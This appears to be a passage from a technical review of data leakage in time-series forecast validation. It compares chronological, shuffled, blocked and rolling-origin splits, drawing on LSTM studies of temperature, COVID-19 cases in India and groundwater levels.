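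Leaving a gap of any size between training and test windows doesn't remove the effect of later regimes, because a training window from two years after the test period still contains data from those later conditions. Only a chronological split removes it. When the horizon is longer than one step, a chronological split also requires dropping training windows whose targets cross the boundary, such as window 3 of the umbrella series. The general rule in *4Cast Lab* (2026), a paper on a forecasting application, is to drop the last h − 1 training rows for a horizon of h. Users of that application have to set this themselves.

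### Leaks from processing the whole series first

A chronological split doesn't prevent leakage from steps that a researcher applies to the whole series before splitting it. Hewamalage and colleagues list smoothing, decomposition and scaling among these steps.

Scaling usually causes the mildest leak. If the shopkeeper rescales all ten days to the range from 0 to 1, the 17 on day 6 becomes 0.42, which implies that sales at some point go far above 17. If she scales by the six training days alone, the 17 becomes 0.83 and the 24 on day 10 becomes 2.0. That last value is outside the 0 to 1 range, but a real forecaster would face the same situation.

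Smoothing can put a test value directly into an input. A three-day average centered on day 6 is (18 + 17 + 20)/3 = 18.3, and the 20 is the sales figure for day 7. An average of days 4 to 6 is 17 and uses no future values.

Decomposition separates a series into slow and fast components, which many published forecasting models then predict separately. *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* (2025) proves that one common method, the empirical wavelet transform, has the same defect as the centered average. Its filters are symmetric, so each component at month t weights later months as heavily as equally distant earlier ones. Repeating the decomposition at every forecast date, with only the data available by then, fixes this. *A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning* (2023) cites 15 earlier works that decomposed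 the entire series once and then split it.

### The Hidden Leaks experiments

Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how much it matters whether researchers cut windows before or after the split. They used 1,462 daily mean temperatures from 2013 to 2017 and an LSTM with one layer of 64 units. They compared three validation schemes:

- a two-way split, with the first 80 percent of the series for training and the last 20 percent for testing
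- a three-way split, with 70 percent for training, 10 percent for validation and 20 percent for testing
- ten-fold cross-validation

In the "leaky" version they cut the windows from the whole series and then split them. In the "clean" version they split the series first and cut windows inside each part. They repeated each of these experiments ten times without fixing the seed, and expressed the effect as

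RMSE gain = (RMSE_clean − RMSE_leaky) / RMSE_clean × 100

A positive gain means that the leaky procedure makes the network look better than the clean one does.

| Input days | Days ahead | Two-way gain | Three-way gain | Ten-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.16% | 1.93% | 3.68% |
| 7 | 1 | 2.27% | 2.75% | 7.17% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.15% | 4.60% | 4.81% |
| 10 | 2 | −2.46% | 1.64% | 19.29% |
| 10 | 3 | 2.56% | 4.97% | 20.51% |

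Albelali and Ahmed conclude that ten-fold cross-validation is the scheme most vulnerable to leakage, especially at longer horizons. The direction of this effect makes sense because a two-way split has one boundary where windows can straddle training and test data, while most of the ten folds have two boundaries around a smaller test set.

The gains above 19 percent are harder to explain, and they do not come from shuffling. The folds described in the methods section are unbroken blocks of the series, so copied values can affect only windows near the edges. With ten input days and a forecast three days ahead, at most 24 of the roughly 145 windows in each fold overlap with training data. Even if the leak removed all the error on those 24 windows, the RMSE would fall by only about 9 percent, assuming errors were otherwise even across the fold. Li also found almost no false skill with unbroken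 folds.

The two versions don't score exactly the same days, because cutting windows inside a fold uses up its first days as inputs, and this probably contributed to the 20.51 percent. Removing a fold from the middle of the series also leaves the training data in two pieces. Any windows that joined them would place days from either side of the gap next to each other, which could raise the clean error.

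The 19.29 percent figure is even less certain. The ten clean runs behind it had a standard deviation of 0.47, compared with 0.07 or less for the other clean ten-fold results, which suggests that at least one run failed. The gap is 2.7 times its standard error, about the same ratio as the 2.6 for the two-way split's gain of −2.46 percent, which Albelali and Ahmed attribute to chance. The leaky ten-fold error also fell from 1.86 to 1.68 when the forecast moved from one day ahead to two, although forecasting further ahead should be harder.

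Before the clean and leaky tests, Albelali and Ahmed tested shuffling more directly by training the LSTM for 50 epochs with random and with sequential splits. They cut the windows before splitting in both cases. The ten-fold RMSE was 1.67 with random splits and 1.85 with sequential ones, so shuffling lowered it by about 10 percent. The standard deviation across runs was 0.01 in both cases. Every window is tested once either way, so a difference in test days cannot explain the gap. With the two-way split, the RMSE was 1.63 for random and 1.78 for sequential. The paper is inconsistent about the ten-fold experiments, because the methods section describes them all as unshuffled but the results table labels the 1.67 result as random.

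Results from one small LSTM on one temperature series can show that cutting the series into windows before or after the split affects the score, and that the effect depends on the validation scheme, but they can't establish how large the effect typically is. Temperature is smooth and repeats every year, so a network trained on three other years has already learned roughly what a given month looks like. Without that regularity, accuracy might drop more under a clean split. A larger network could fit individual training windows more closely and gain more from near copies of them in the test data. Albelali and Ahmed call for tests on other architectures and on data from energy, finance and medicine.

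The clean ten-fold version also has leakage in the wider sense, because for nine of the ten folds the network trains on data from after the test period. The RMSE gain therefore measures the difference between a procedure with more leakage and one with less, not the difference between a procedure with leakage and a real forecast.

### Why averaging over many shuffles does not help

A researcher who worries about a lucky split might shuffle 100 times and report the mean. This solves a different problem. Let e be the error that a forecaster would have in real use, and ê the estimate of it from a test. The expected squared mistake in the estimate has two parts:

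E[(ê − e)²] = (E[ê] − e)² + Var(ê)

The first part is the squared bias, which measures how far the estimate is off on average. The second is the variance, which measures how much the estimate changes from one attempt to another.

O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, divide the variance further, into a part that comes from having one particular dataset and a part that comes from the random assignment to training and test. For the average of K random splits, the whole expression becomes

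bias² + V_data + V_split / K

Only the last term shrinks as K grows. O'Connell and Speiser assume independent observations, so their theory does not include leakage bias. In an ordered series, every shuffle puts near neighbors of the test windows into training. This leakage makes every score too low, so averaging 100 scores does not remove the bias.

Li's experiment can separate bias from noise because the true skill is known to be zero. Averaged over eight freshly generated series, the shuffled test gave a skill of 0.318 with a standard error of 0.012. A chronological test on the last 20 percent of each series gave 0.044 with a standard error of 0.028. The chronological estimate is more than twice as noisy, but it is within two standard errors of zero, while the shuffled estimate is 26 standard errors away. Adding more series would reduce the noise in the shuffled estimate but not its bias.

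Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models*, found the same pattern in real data. They estimated the fuel use of a Canadian Coast Guard icebreaker from its speed, draft and surroundings, using one record per second. Consecutive records are almost identical, although the task doesn't involve forecasting from past values or overlapping windows. They repeated a random 80/20 split with ten seeds and compared the results with a chronological 80/20 split of the same records.

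| Model | RMSE, mean of ten random splits (liters per hour) | RMSE, chronological split |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 17.33 ± 0.04 | 187.81 |
| XGBoost (gradient boosting) | 23.26 ± 0.08 | 168.98 |
| Ridge regression (linear) | 77.14 ± 0.07 | 65.02 |

For the random forest, the two estimates differ by about 170 liters per hour. If the chronological estimate is right, the squared bias is about 29,000, while the variance between random splits is 0.0016. Averaging ten splits reduces that variance to 0.00016 but does not change the bias. The "± 0.04" correctly measures the variation between splits, but a reader could easily mistake it for the uncertainty about how the model would perform at sea.

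The chronological figure is uncertain because it comes from a single test period. But the linear model did better on that period than under random splits, so the period was not simply harder. The random forest ranked first of the three models under random splits and last under the chronological split, which contradicts a common defense of random splits, that leakage helps all models equally and so preserves their ranking. Flexible models can fit the fine detail that neighboring records share, which a linear model with a handful of weights mostly cannot do.

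Retraining with new seeds doesn't change the bias either. In the bearing study, the leaky accuracy of 99.9 percent had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points over five seeds, while the chunked version had a standard deviation of 15.5 points. Judged by spread alone, the leaky result would look more reliable. Li notes that tuning makes the bias worse, because a search that ranks settings by a leaky score tends to select those that benefit most from the leak.

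## One study that used both splits: COVID-19 cases in India

Chandra, Jain and Chauhan (2022), in *Deep learning via LSTM models for COVID-19 infection forecasting in India*, trained three kinds of LSTM 30 times each and reported the models' errors under both a random and a chronological split. Readers can use their tables to check whether a ranking that is stable across seeds is also stable across splits.

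### What they trained and tested

Chandra and colleagues used three series of new daily cases: all of India, Delhi, and Maharashtra, the state with the most cases. The data run from 15 April 2020 to 27 September 2021 and include two waves, in which national cases peaked at 97,894 a day in September 2020 and 401,078 a day around 7 May 2021. They smoothed each series with a three-day rolling mean, then trained a plain LSTM, a bidirectional LSTM and an encoder-decoder LSTM to forecast the next four days from the last six. Each published RMSE is an average over the four horizons and 30 runs.

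The chronological split, called a "static split" in the paper, used data up to 15 May 2021 for training and data from 16 May to 27 September for testing. The random split used the shuffled dataset, with training and test sets the same sizes as in the chronological split.

Chandra, Jain and Chauhan (2021) posted a first version of the paper under the same title, with data only to 1 December 2020. That version also reports 220 windows under the random split and 211 under the static one. These counts fit ten-day windows that start one day apart. The 231 days give 229 smoothed values and therefore 220 windows, and cutting the windows separately on each side of the boundary loses the nine that would cross it. The static split therefore had no windows that crossed the boundary. In the random split, neighboring windows shared nine of their ten days, so when one went into training and the other into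 the test set, the training data contained copies of test values.

Two other possible leaks, from smoothing and scaling, did not affect the national series. The counts on each side of the boundary fit a rolling mean that uses only the current and earlier days, so the smoothing put no future values into the inputs. Chandra and colleagues scaled each series by its maximum over the whole period, but India's maximum came before 16 May 2021, so it was in the training data.

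### The ranking reverses

These are the results for networks that saw only the series they were forecasting (mean RMSE ± standard deviation over 30 runs, in cases per day):

| Series | Network | Random split | Static split |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | LSTM | 19,734 ± 1,703 | 35,540 ± 6,728 |
| India | Bidirectional | 21,058 ± 1,746 | 37,948 ± 6,301 |
| India | Encoder-decoder | 10,732 ± 1,038 | 62,595 ± 8,932 |
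| Delhi | LSTM | 1,568 ± 34 | 266 ± 30 |
| Delhi | Bidirectional | 1,628 ± 75 | 242 ± 22 |
| Delhi | Encoder-decoder | 825 ± 2 | 435 ± 185 |
| Maharashtra | LSTM | 4,762 ± 195 | 1,925 ± 160 |
| Maharashtra | Bidirectional | 4,653 ± 214 | 1,748 ± 195 |
| Maharashtra | Encoder-decoder | 2,365 ± 146 | 1,594 ± 543 |

For India, the encoder-decoder network has about half the error of the other two networks under the random split, but by far the largest error under the static split. The same reversal occurs for Delhi. For Maharashtra, the encoder-decoder has the lowest error under both splits, but its lead over the bidirectional network shrinks from 49 percent under the random split to 9 percent under the static split.

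We can check whether chance in training could explain this by dividing the gap between two networks by their typical standard deviation, √((s₁² + s₂²)/2). The next table shows the result for the encoder-decoder and the better of the other two networks. A plus sign means the encoder-decoder had the lower error.

| Series | Random split | Static split |
|---|---|---|
| India | +6.4 | −3.4 |
| Delhi | +30.9 | −1.5 |
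| Maharashtra | +12.5 | +0.4 |

With 30 runs of each network, the standard error of a gap is about 0.26 of these units, so the two gaps for India are about 25 and 13 standard errors. Both rankings are clear across seeds, but they contradict each other. In either column alone, the 95 percent intervals for the encoder-decoder lie far from the others, and nothing shows that the other split gives the opposite order. Using 300 runs of each network instead of 30 would narrow the intervals but would not remove the contradiction.

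The evidence from the states is weaker. In Delhi, the gap between the bidirectional and encoder-decoder models on the static split is 5.7 standard errors, so the bidirectional model clearly has the better mean. But the encoder-decoder's runs vary so much that one of them would beat a single bidirectional run about 15 percent of the time, assuming normally distributed errors. In Maharashtra, the static-split gap is only 1.5 standard errors, too small to establish a winner.

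The study can't show why the ranking reverses. Under the random split, the training data contained near copies of the test windows, but it also included examples from all of both waves. Under the static split, training data ended about eight days after the national peak, so it included hardly any of the fall from 400,000 cases a day that the networks then had to forecast. Testing on unbroken blocks from different parts of the two waves would help separate the effect of the near copies from the effect of training on both waves in full.

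The static forecasts for India may have had a systematic fault. Chandra and colleagues note that the error shrank as the horizon grew, although forecasting further ahead should be harder. Forecasts that were consistently too low would produce this pattern, since the falling case count would approach them over the four days. The paper doesn't report the direction of the errors, so this is only a possible explanation.

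The paper has no persistence forecast either, but the error of such a forecast has a rough upper limit. If cases fall steadily by a total of D over N test windows, and never by more than m in a day, the persistence RMSE at a horizon of h days is at most h√(mD/N). With D = 390,000 (the highest weekly average), m = 20,000 and N = 126 (the number of windows that fit into the test period), the average over the four horizons is below 20,000. All three networks in the table had static errors above 35,000 for India, so they probably did worse than repeating the last value, in which case none of them is worth using there, whatever its rank.

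### Adding data from other states

Chandra and colleagues also trained "multivariate" networks, which took several series as input. The Delhi networks used case counts from Delhi, Rajasthan, Uttar Pradesh and Haryana. The Maharashtra networks used counts from Maharashtra and three other states, and the national networks used counts from every state.

| Series | Network | Random split | Static split |
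|---|---|---|---|
| India | LSTM | 19,524 ± 496 | 13,325 ± 2,145 |
| India | Bidirectional | 18,677 ± 521 | 9,271 ± 1,438 |
| India | Encoder-decoder | 22,274 ± 2,174 | 15,250 ± 6,356 |
| Delhi | LSTM | 1,413 ± 38 | 1,693 ± 650 |
| Delhi | Bidirectional | 1,449 ± 43 | 2,021 ± 259 |
| Delhi | Encoder-decoder | 1,621 ± 163 | 801 ± 394 |
| Maharashtra | LSTM | 3,981 ± 162 | 1,983 ± 414 |
| Maharashtra | Bidirectional | 3,888 ± 108 | 1,886 ± 389 |
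| Maharashtra | Encoder-decoder | 4,925 ± 503 | 2,211 ± 478 |

For Delhi, the encoder-decoder's rank again reverses between the splits, but in the opposite direction. It is last under the random split and first under the static one, by 1.8 and 1.7 standard deviations. For India and Maharashtra, the bidirectional network is first and the encoder-decoder last under both splits. These results don't support a general rule that leakage helps the encoder-decoder most, although the first table might suggest one.

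The paper's text reports more wins for the encoder-decoder than its tables show. The text describes the encoder-decoder as the best multivariate network on all three series under the static split, but in the table it ranks first only for Delhi. The text mentions only one univariate case where the encoder-decoder lost, India under the static split, and omits the bidirectional network's win for Delhi. Across all twelve comparisons, the encoder-decoder and the bidirectional network each win five, and the plain LSTM wins two.

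The paper concludes that the univariate encoder-decoder with a random split gives the best test performance overall. It does have the lowest error for each series among the random-split results, but across both tables the lowest error for every series comes from a static split. Raw errors from different splits aren't comparable, however.

A second conclusion depends on the choice of column. Chandra and colleagues infer that data from adjacent states had little effect, because the multivariate networks didn't outperform the univariate ones. Under the static split, adding the states cut the national error by 63 percent for the plain LSTM and by 76 percent for each of the others. Part of this reduction may come from a difference in depth, since the multivariate LSTM and bidirectional networks also had one hidden layer instead of two. For Delhi, adding the states substantially raised every network's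 error under the static split.

Later readers may see only a summary of the study. *Time series forecasting of COVID-19 infections and deaths in Alpha and Delta* cites it as evidence that the encoder-decoder generally performed best in Indian states, without mentioning the split. It also describes the study as comparing two-month forecasts for ten states, but the published errors are for forecasts of one to four days for India and two states.

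### Why random-split errors are higher for Delhi and Maharashtra

All the univariate errors for Delhi and Maharashtra are higher under the random split, even though leakage should make its test easier. This is probably because the two test sets contain different days. In the paper's cumulative totals, Delhi gains 486,903 cases between the March and April 2021 columns, or about 16,000 a day, but only 12,445 between the May and September columns, or about 100 a day. Over the same periods, Maharashtra's rate falls from nearly 60,000 a day to about 6,500. The static test set consists mostly of these later months with fewer new cases, whereas the random one contains about a quarter of all windows, drawn from the whole series, including the peaks.

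RMSE is in cases per day, so it tends to grow with the number of cases. A forecaster that is always wrong by 10 percent misses by 10 cases on a quiet day with 100 cases and by 1,600 on a peak day with 16,000. The same forecaster has an RMSE of 10 on a test set of only quiet days, but about 360 if one day in twenty is a peak day.

India's univariate errors show the opposite pattern because its static test period began shortly after the national peak, when case counts were still very high and about to fall steeply.

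The first version of the paper is a useful check because its static test period was 1 October to 1 December 2020. The bidirectional results, omitted here, are close to those of the plain LSTM.

| Series | LSTM, random | Encoder-decoder, random | LSTM, static | Encoder-decoder, static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 22,723 ± 811 | 7,732 ± 272 | 10,636 ± 268 | 12,125 ± 1,663 |
| Delhi | 1,403 ± 67 | 1,690 ± 79 | 3,441 ± 506 | 3,488 ± 234 |
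| Maharashtra | 5,017 ± 243 | 5,361 ± 276 | 2,698 ± 210 | 2,503 ± 266 |

Here Delhi's errors with the static split are more than twice those with the random split, the opposite of the result in the final version. Delhi had its largest peak of 2020 in November, inside the test period, and added about 6,100 cases a day that month. Chandra and colleagues attributed the difference between regions to the number of peaks, three in Delhi and one in India and Maharashtra. The number of cases on the test days is a more direct explanation, and it also accounts for the change between versions.

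The national reversal appears in both versions, so it isn't specific to one test period. The state results are less stable. In the first version, the encoder-decoder is not first in either Delhi column, and in Maharashtra it is last under the random split and first under the static one. The conclusion in that version was that the plain LSTM did much better in most cases, but the conclusion in the final version, with ten more months of data, was in favor of the encoder-decoder.

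A fair comparison across splits requires rescaling, for example by dividing each RMSE by that of the persistence forecast on the same days. Without the persistence RMSE, networks within a column can still be compared, because they are tested on the same case levels. In the final univariate results for India, Delhi and Maharashtra, the encoder-decoder's error is respectively 0.54, 0.53 and 0.50 times the plain LSTM's under the random split, and 1.76, 1.64 and 0.83 times under the static split.

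### One shuffle or thirty?

Chandra and colleagues state that the 30 runs differ in their starting weights and biases, but don't mention reshuffling the data before each run. The standard deviations in the random-split columns include split variance if they did reshuffle, but only variation from training if they shuffled once.

The small spread between runs suggests that the study shuffled the windows once and used the same split for every run. The random test set had about 130 windows. Drawing a new one for each run would by itself change the RMSE by roughly 3 to 5 percent if errors were equally large throughout the series, and by more if they were concentrated in the waves. For the univariate encoder-decoder on Delhi, that is 20 to 45 cases, but the published standard deviation is 2. This figure could be a misprint, but the plain LSTM's spread on Delhi is also small, at 2.2 percent of its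 mean. If there was only one shuffle, each random-split result depends on one draw of test days, and another draw might change the differences in error between networks.

### The reason for the random split, and the two-month outlook

Chandra and colleagues tried both splits to find the better strategy for creating training and test sets. This treats the split like a model setting to be chosen by its results. But a lower error may only mean that the test was easier, so it isn't a reason to prefer one split.

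In the first version, they argue for random splitting on the grounds that a network should predict better if it can learn from more peaks. This is a sensible reason to train the final network on the whole history, including the latest wave, but not to score networks on shuffled data. A researcher can choose the network with a chronological test and then retrain it on everything. Random splitting is worse for both training and scoring, since it withholds a quarter of the windows from training and still gives a misleading score.

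For the October and November 2021 outlook, Chandra and colleagues used univariate networks trained on a random split and fed each four-day forecast back in as input, for 15 rounds in total. They had planned to use the best model but chose the plain and bidirectional LSTMs, which had about twice the encoder-decoder's error under the random split. The four-day test errors are also weak evidence of how accurate a recursive forecast would be over 60 days.

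The networks forecast a general decline, and the paper concludes that another wave in those two months was unlikely. The paper's first version had a similar forecast for December 2020 and January 2021. That forecast was right about the direction in Delhi, where cumulative cases rose by about 184,000 between the November and December columns and by 65,000 between December and January. But cases there had already started to fall in mid-November, so forecasting a further decline was not a hard test. A second wave began in February, and its national peak was four times as high as that of the first wave.

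The shaded band around each outlook comes from 30 runs with different starting weights. It shows how much the networks' forecasts varied, but doesn't account for a possible new variant or change in restrictions, which could move all 30 forecasts in the same direction.

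## When random or repeated splits suit ordered data

A chronological split prevents leakage, but it usually tests a forecaster on a single period, which may be unusual. In the COVID-19 study, the test period began days after the national peak and consisted largely of a steep fall. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that with one series and one cut-off date, a researcher gets only one forecast for each step of the horizon. If the cut-off falls just before Christmas, the error may mainly reflect how hard Christmas is to forecast.

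A single split also wastes data. In an 80/20 split, four fifths of the values are never used for testing. Five-fold cross-validation tests on every value once, which gives five times as many test errors. If errors on different days were independent, this would cut the standard error of the estimate by more than half. That is a large gain on a short series and the best argument for splitting at random.

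### When ordinary cross-validation is valid

Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) showed in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* that ordinary k-fold cross-validation, with shuffled windows, is valid for purely autoregressive models with uncorrelated errors. A purely autoregressive model takes only past values of the series as input. Its errors are uncorrelated if a high error on one day makes neither a high nor a low error more likely on another day. The series must also be stationary, meaning that its mean, its variance and the correlations between values a fixed distance apart don't change over time.

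To see why these conditions matter, write the next value as yₜ = g(xₜ) + εₜ. Here xₜ is the input window, g(xₜ) the best possible forecast from it, and εₜ the noise that no forecaster could know in advance. A network trained without this window forecasts ĝ(xₜ), and its expected squared error is

σ² + E[(g(xₜ) − ĝ(xₜ))²] + 2E[εₜ(g(xₜ) − ĝ(xₜ))]

A real forecast's error also includes the noise variance, σ², and the squared distance between the network and the best forecaster. The product with εₜ is zero for a real forecast, because εₜ has not happened yet when training ends. In a shuffled test, this product is negative if training has pulled ĝ(xₜ) toward the noise in the test value, which makes the measured error too low.

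Uncorrelated errors remove the main source of that pull, because the noise in neighboring targets gives no information about εₜ. Copied values also do much less harm when the horizon is one step, because each value is then the target of only one window. In the umbrella series, the 20 sold on day 7 is the target only in (16, 18, 17) → 20. It is an input in three other windows, such as (18, 17, 20) → 22. Training on that window teaches the network what tends to follow a 20, which helps little in forecasting the 20 itself.

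But the help is not exactly zero. *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation* (Lusompa, 2025) argues that Bergmeir and colleagues treat the product with εₜ as approximately zero when it generally is not. Its counterexample is the simplest autoregressive series, yₜ = ρyₜ₋₁ + εₜ, fitted with the correct model. The noise εₜ is part of yₜ, which is the input of the next training window, and it persists in later values. It therefore affects the estimate of ρ, and so the forecast for the test window. The product is certain to be zero only for the last value in the series, because no windows come after it.

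The bias Lusompa identifies disappears as the series grows, because a single value then has hardly any influence on the fitted model. The bias can differ between models, so on a short series it could change their ranking. Lusompa gives no figures for its size. The bias weakens the claim that shuffling is exactly valid, but it does not show that shuffling is seriously misleading under the conditions that Bergmeir and colleagues set.

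### What breaks the result

The errors become correlated if the model has too few lags (past values used as inputs). Suppose umbrella sales depend on the last seven days but the network receives only three. During a long wet spell, it will underestimate sales day after day. A shuffled split puts some of those days in training and others in the test set, so the network can learn part of the correction for the test days from neighboring days in the training set. Conversely, Bergmeir writes in a section of *Forecasting* (2020) that the result holds especially well for models that overfit, since they leave little pattern in their errors.

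Hewamalage and colleagues recommend checking for this problem with the Ljung–Box test, which detects correlation in a model's errors across a range of lags. If the errors are correlated, cross-validation will underestimate the true error, and the model needs improving anyway. The *CVar* function by Caceres and Hyndman, in a forecasting package for R, runs k-fold cross-validation on autoregressive models and applies this test, using 24 lags by default.

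A trend breaks the stationarity condition. If the trend is regular, a researcher can remove it, along with any seasonal pattern, and cross-validate the model on the remainder. Hewamalage and colleagues consider this sound as long as the remainder is stationary.

Gradual changes in how a series behaves are harder to remove. Schnaubelt (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, simulated autoregressive series whose mean, variance or coefficients drifted or jumped, and applied linear models, random forests and small neural networks to them. Cross-validation estimated error most accurately when the series was stationary. As the changes grew stronger, its estimates worsened fastest and became less accurate than those from schemes that kept training data earlier than test data. Schnaubelt then used daily data from 1990 to 2015 to predict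 which S&P 500 stocks would beat the median. Shuffled cross-validation gave the worst error estimates, and the difference from the time-ordered schemes was about 10 percent of the estimated error.

No split of past data can reveal a break that has not happened yet. Hewamalage and colleagues note that if such a break occurs, even a time-ordered test would greatly underestimate the forecast error.

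The result of Bergmeir and colleagues does not hold for multi-step targets, even when the model is correct and the series is stationary, because the forecast errors are correlated. In Lusompa's example series, the best two-step forecast made on day t has the error εₜ₊₂ + ρεₜ₊₁, and the one made a day later has the error εₜ₊₃ + ρεₜ₊₂. Both errors contain εₜ₊₂, so their correlation is ρ/(1 + ρ²), or 0.49 if ρ is 0.8. Li's 20-day sums of random returns are an extreme case. The studies by Chandra and colleagues and by Saidd all use horizons of several steps, so the result does not justify shuffling in any of them.

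A gap around each test point removes the shared noise. *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (2023) describes a version that tests one observation at a time and leaves out the l observations on either side. This discards little data but requires one training run for every observation, which is rarely practical for a neural network. Applying a gap to shuffled folds requires fewer runs but leaves almost no training data. With a 24-step horizon, a training window shares targets with the 23 windows on each side, and it can be kept only if none of those 46 neighbors is in the test set. If a fifth of all windows are in the test set, the chance of that is 0.8⁴⁶, or about 1 in 29,000.

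Stateful networks rule out shuffled folds altogether, because removing scattered test values interrupts the sequence along which they carry their state.

### Testing on several periods without shuffling

Researchers can test on several periods and still keep stretches of the series intact. The diagram shows three ways to do this over twelve months, with shuffled cross-validation for comparison. An "o" marks a training month, an "X" a test month and a "-" an unused month.

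```
                                J F M A M J J A S O N D
Shuffled cross-validation
  one of four rounds            o X o o o o X o o o X o

Blocked cross-validation
  round 1                       X X X o o o o o o o o o
  round 2                       o o o X X X o o o o o o
  round 3                       o o o o o o X X X o o o
  round 4                       o o o o o o o o o X X X

Rolling-origin evaluation
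  round 1                       o o o o o o X X - - - -
  round 2                       o o o o o o o o X X - -
  round 3                       o o o o o o o o o o X X

Repeated holdout
  cut-off drawn: end of Sept.   - - o o o o o o o X - -
  cut-off drawn: end of July    o o o o o o o X - - - -
  cut-off drawn: end of Oct.    - - - o o o o o o o X -
```

Blocked cross-validation divides the series into unbroken blocks and tests on each in turn, as in Li's experiment. It uses all the data, but in every round except the last, the network trains on months after the test block.

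Rolling-origin evaluation (also called time-series cross-validation or prequential evaluation) moves the cut-off date forward each round and tests on the period just after it. In the expanding version shown here, the training set grows with each round. In the rolling-window version, the oldest months drop out as new ones enter, which helps if old data no longer resemble the present. The main drawback is that early rounds may have little training data.

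The researcher must also decide whether to retrain the network at each cut-off or only feed it the newer values as inputs. Hewamalage and colleagues report that machine-learning practitioners mostly feed in the newer values and retrain occasionally. Retraining at every cut-off with repeated seeds takes a lot of computation, since ten cut-off dates and 30 seeds require 300 training runs.

Repeated holdout draws the cut-off date at random, trains on a fixed length of data before it and tests on a fixed length after it. The training data always comes before the test data, so this is not a random split in the sense of the earlier sections. Averaging over many cut-off dates reduces the influence of any one test period without adding the leakage bias of a shuffle. However, each network trains on only part of the data, which tends to make the estimated error somewhat too high, and the test periods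 may overlap.

In all three schemes, the rounds share training data, so their errors are not independent and significance tests need a correction.

### Tests on simulated and real series

Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, compared eleven such schemes by how well they predicted a model's later error. They set aside the last 30 percent of each series. Each scheme used only the first 70 percent to produce an estimate of the RMSE. They then retrained the model on that whole 70 percent and measured its actual RMSE on the part they had set aside. The score of a scheme was the absolute difference between the two:

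|estimated RMSE − actual RMSE|

The sign of the difference shows whether the estimate was too optimistic or too pessimistic. They ranked the schemes from most to least accurate for each series, then averaged the ranks.

The simulated data came from three stationary processes that Bergmeir and colleagues had used, with 1,000 series of 200 values from each. The real data were 62 half-hourly, hourly and daily series, 31 of them stationary according to a statistical test. The forecaster was Cubist, which builds a set of rules, each with its own linear formula. A random forest and a linear method led to similar conclusions, but the study did not include neural networks.

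| Series | Best average rank | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, each value depends on the last three | Rolling origin with a gap | Single holdout was worst |
| Simulated, each value depends on the current and previous noise | Blocked cross-validation with a gap | Rolling-origin schemes were worst |
| Simulated, seasonal | No clear winner | Ranks were close and variable |
| All 62 real series | Repeated holdout | Single holdout also did well |
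| 31 stationary real series | Shuffled cross-validation | Repeated holdout was second |
| 31 non-stationary real series | Single and repeated holdout | Shuffled cross-validation was among the worst |

"Single holdout" here means a chronological split with one test period. On real series, the cross-validation schemes tended to underestimate the error and the time-ordered schemes to overestimate it.

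The results for stationary real series support Bergmeir and colleagues, since shuffling did best where their conditions were most likely to hold. All the forecasts were one step ahead, so the results are not evidence for shuffling with longer horizons. The argument that time-ordered tests waste scarce data got less support, because Cerqueira and colleagues found that varying the length of the simulated series from 100 to 3,000 values had no noticeable effect on the accuracy of the estimates.

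Hewamalage and colleagues object that the models in this study did nothing to handle non-stationarity, and that comparing ways to validate a poor model has limited value. The objection is only partly fair, because Cerqueira and colleagues differenced the series that had a trend, although differencing does not remove other changes, such as a rising variance. The study is also limited because it measures the "actual" error on one final period per series. If a series drifts, the period just before the final one will often resemble it most, which favors single holdout.

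Estimating error accurately and choosing the best model are also different tasks. A scheme that understates every model's error by 10 percent still ranks the models correctly, while one with smaller but uneven mistakes may not. *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares, 2021) compared ten schemes for choosing among 50 models on 3,111 series. The schemes picked the model that later proved best only 7 to 10 percent of the time, against 2 percent for a random pick. However, the chosen model's error averaged only 0.28 to 0.58 percent above the best model's, though the gap was considerably larger on short series. With so many similar models, the choice of scheme affects the error a paper reports more than the accuracy of the model it selects.

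### Groundwater levels with two neural networks

In *Validation strategies for deep learning-based groundwater level time series prediction*, Doll, Liesch and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with an LSTM and a one-dimensional convolutional network. They used weekly groundwater levels from 100 wells in the German state of Brandenburg from 1990 to 2020. Half of the series were stationary. The networks forecast the next week's level from the previous 52 weeks of weather, without past levels as input.

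The researchers held back the last 20 percent of each series for the final test. They compared three schemes on the rest: blocked cross-validation with five blocks, repeated holdout with five random cut-off dates, and single holdout. Each time, they trained ten networks with different seeds and used the median forecast. The table shows the median absolute difference between the estimated and actual RMSE, in meters.

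| Network | Wells | Blocked cross-validation | Repeated holdout | Single holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | All 100 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Convolutional | 50 stationary | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Convolutional | 50 non-stationary | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| LSTM | All 100 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| LSTM | 50 stationary | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| LSTM | 50 non-stationary | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

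The median RMSE in the final test was about 0.15 meters for both networks. Estimates from blocked cross-validation were therefore typically off by about a fifth of that RMSE, and estimates from a single holdout by a third or more.

One of the stationary wells shows how testing on a single period can mislead. Groundwater was unusually high during the holdout period, 2010 to 2014, and the LSTM underestimated it, so the RMSE estimate from single holdout differed from the later RMSE by 0.12 meters. In blocked cross-validation, those years were only one of five blocks, and the estimate differed by 0.03 meters. The estimate from repeated holdout differed by 0.06 meters.

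Doll and colleagues conclude that blocked cross-validation is the most accurate scheme for both stationary and non-stationary series, whereas Cerqueira and colleagues favored holdout for non-stationary ones. The evidence against single holdout is fairly consistent, but blocked cross-validation is only slightly more accurate than repeated holdout. Averaged over all wells, blocked cross-validation missed by 0.06 meters and repeated holdout by 0.07 with either network, and the standard deviation between wells was about 0.10. For the LSTM on non-stationary wells, both schemes missed by an average of 0.09 meters.

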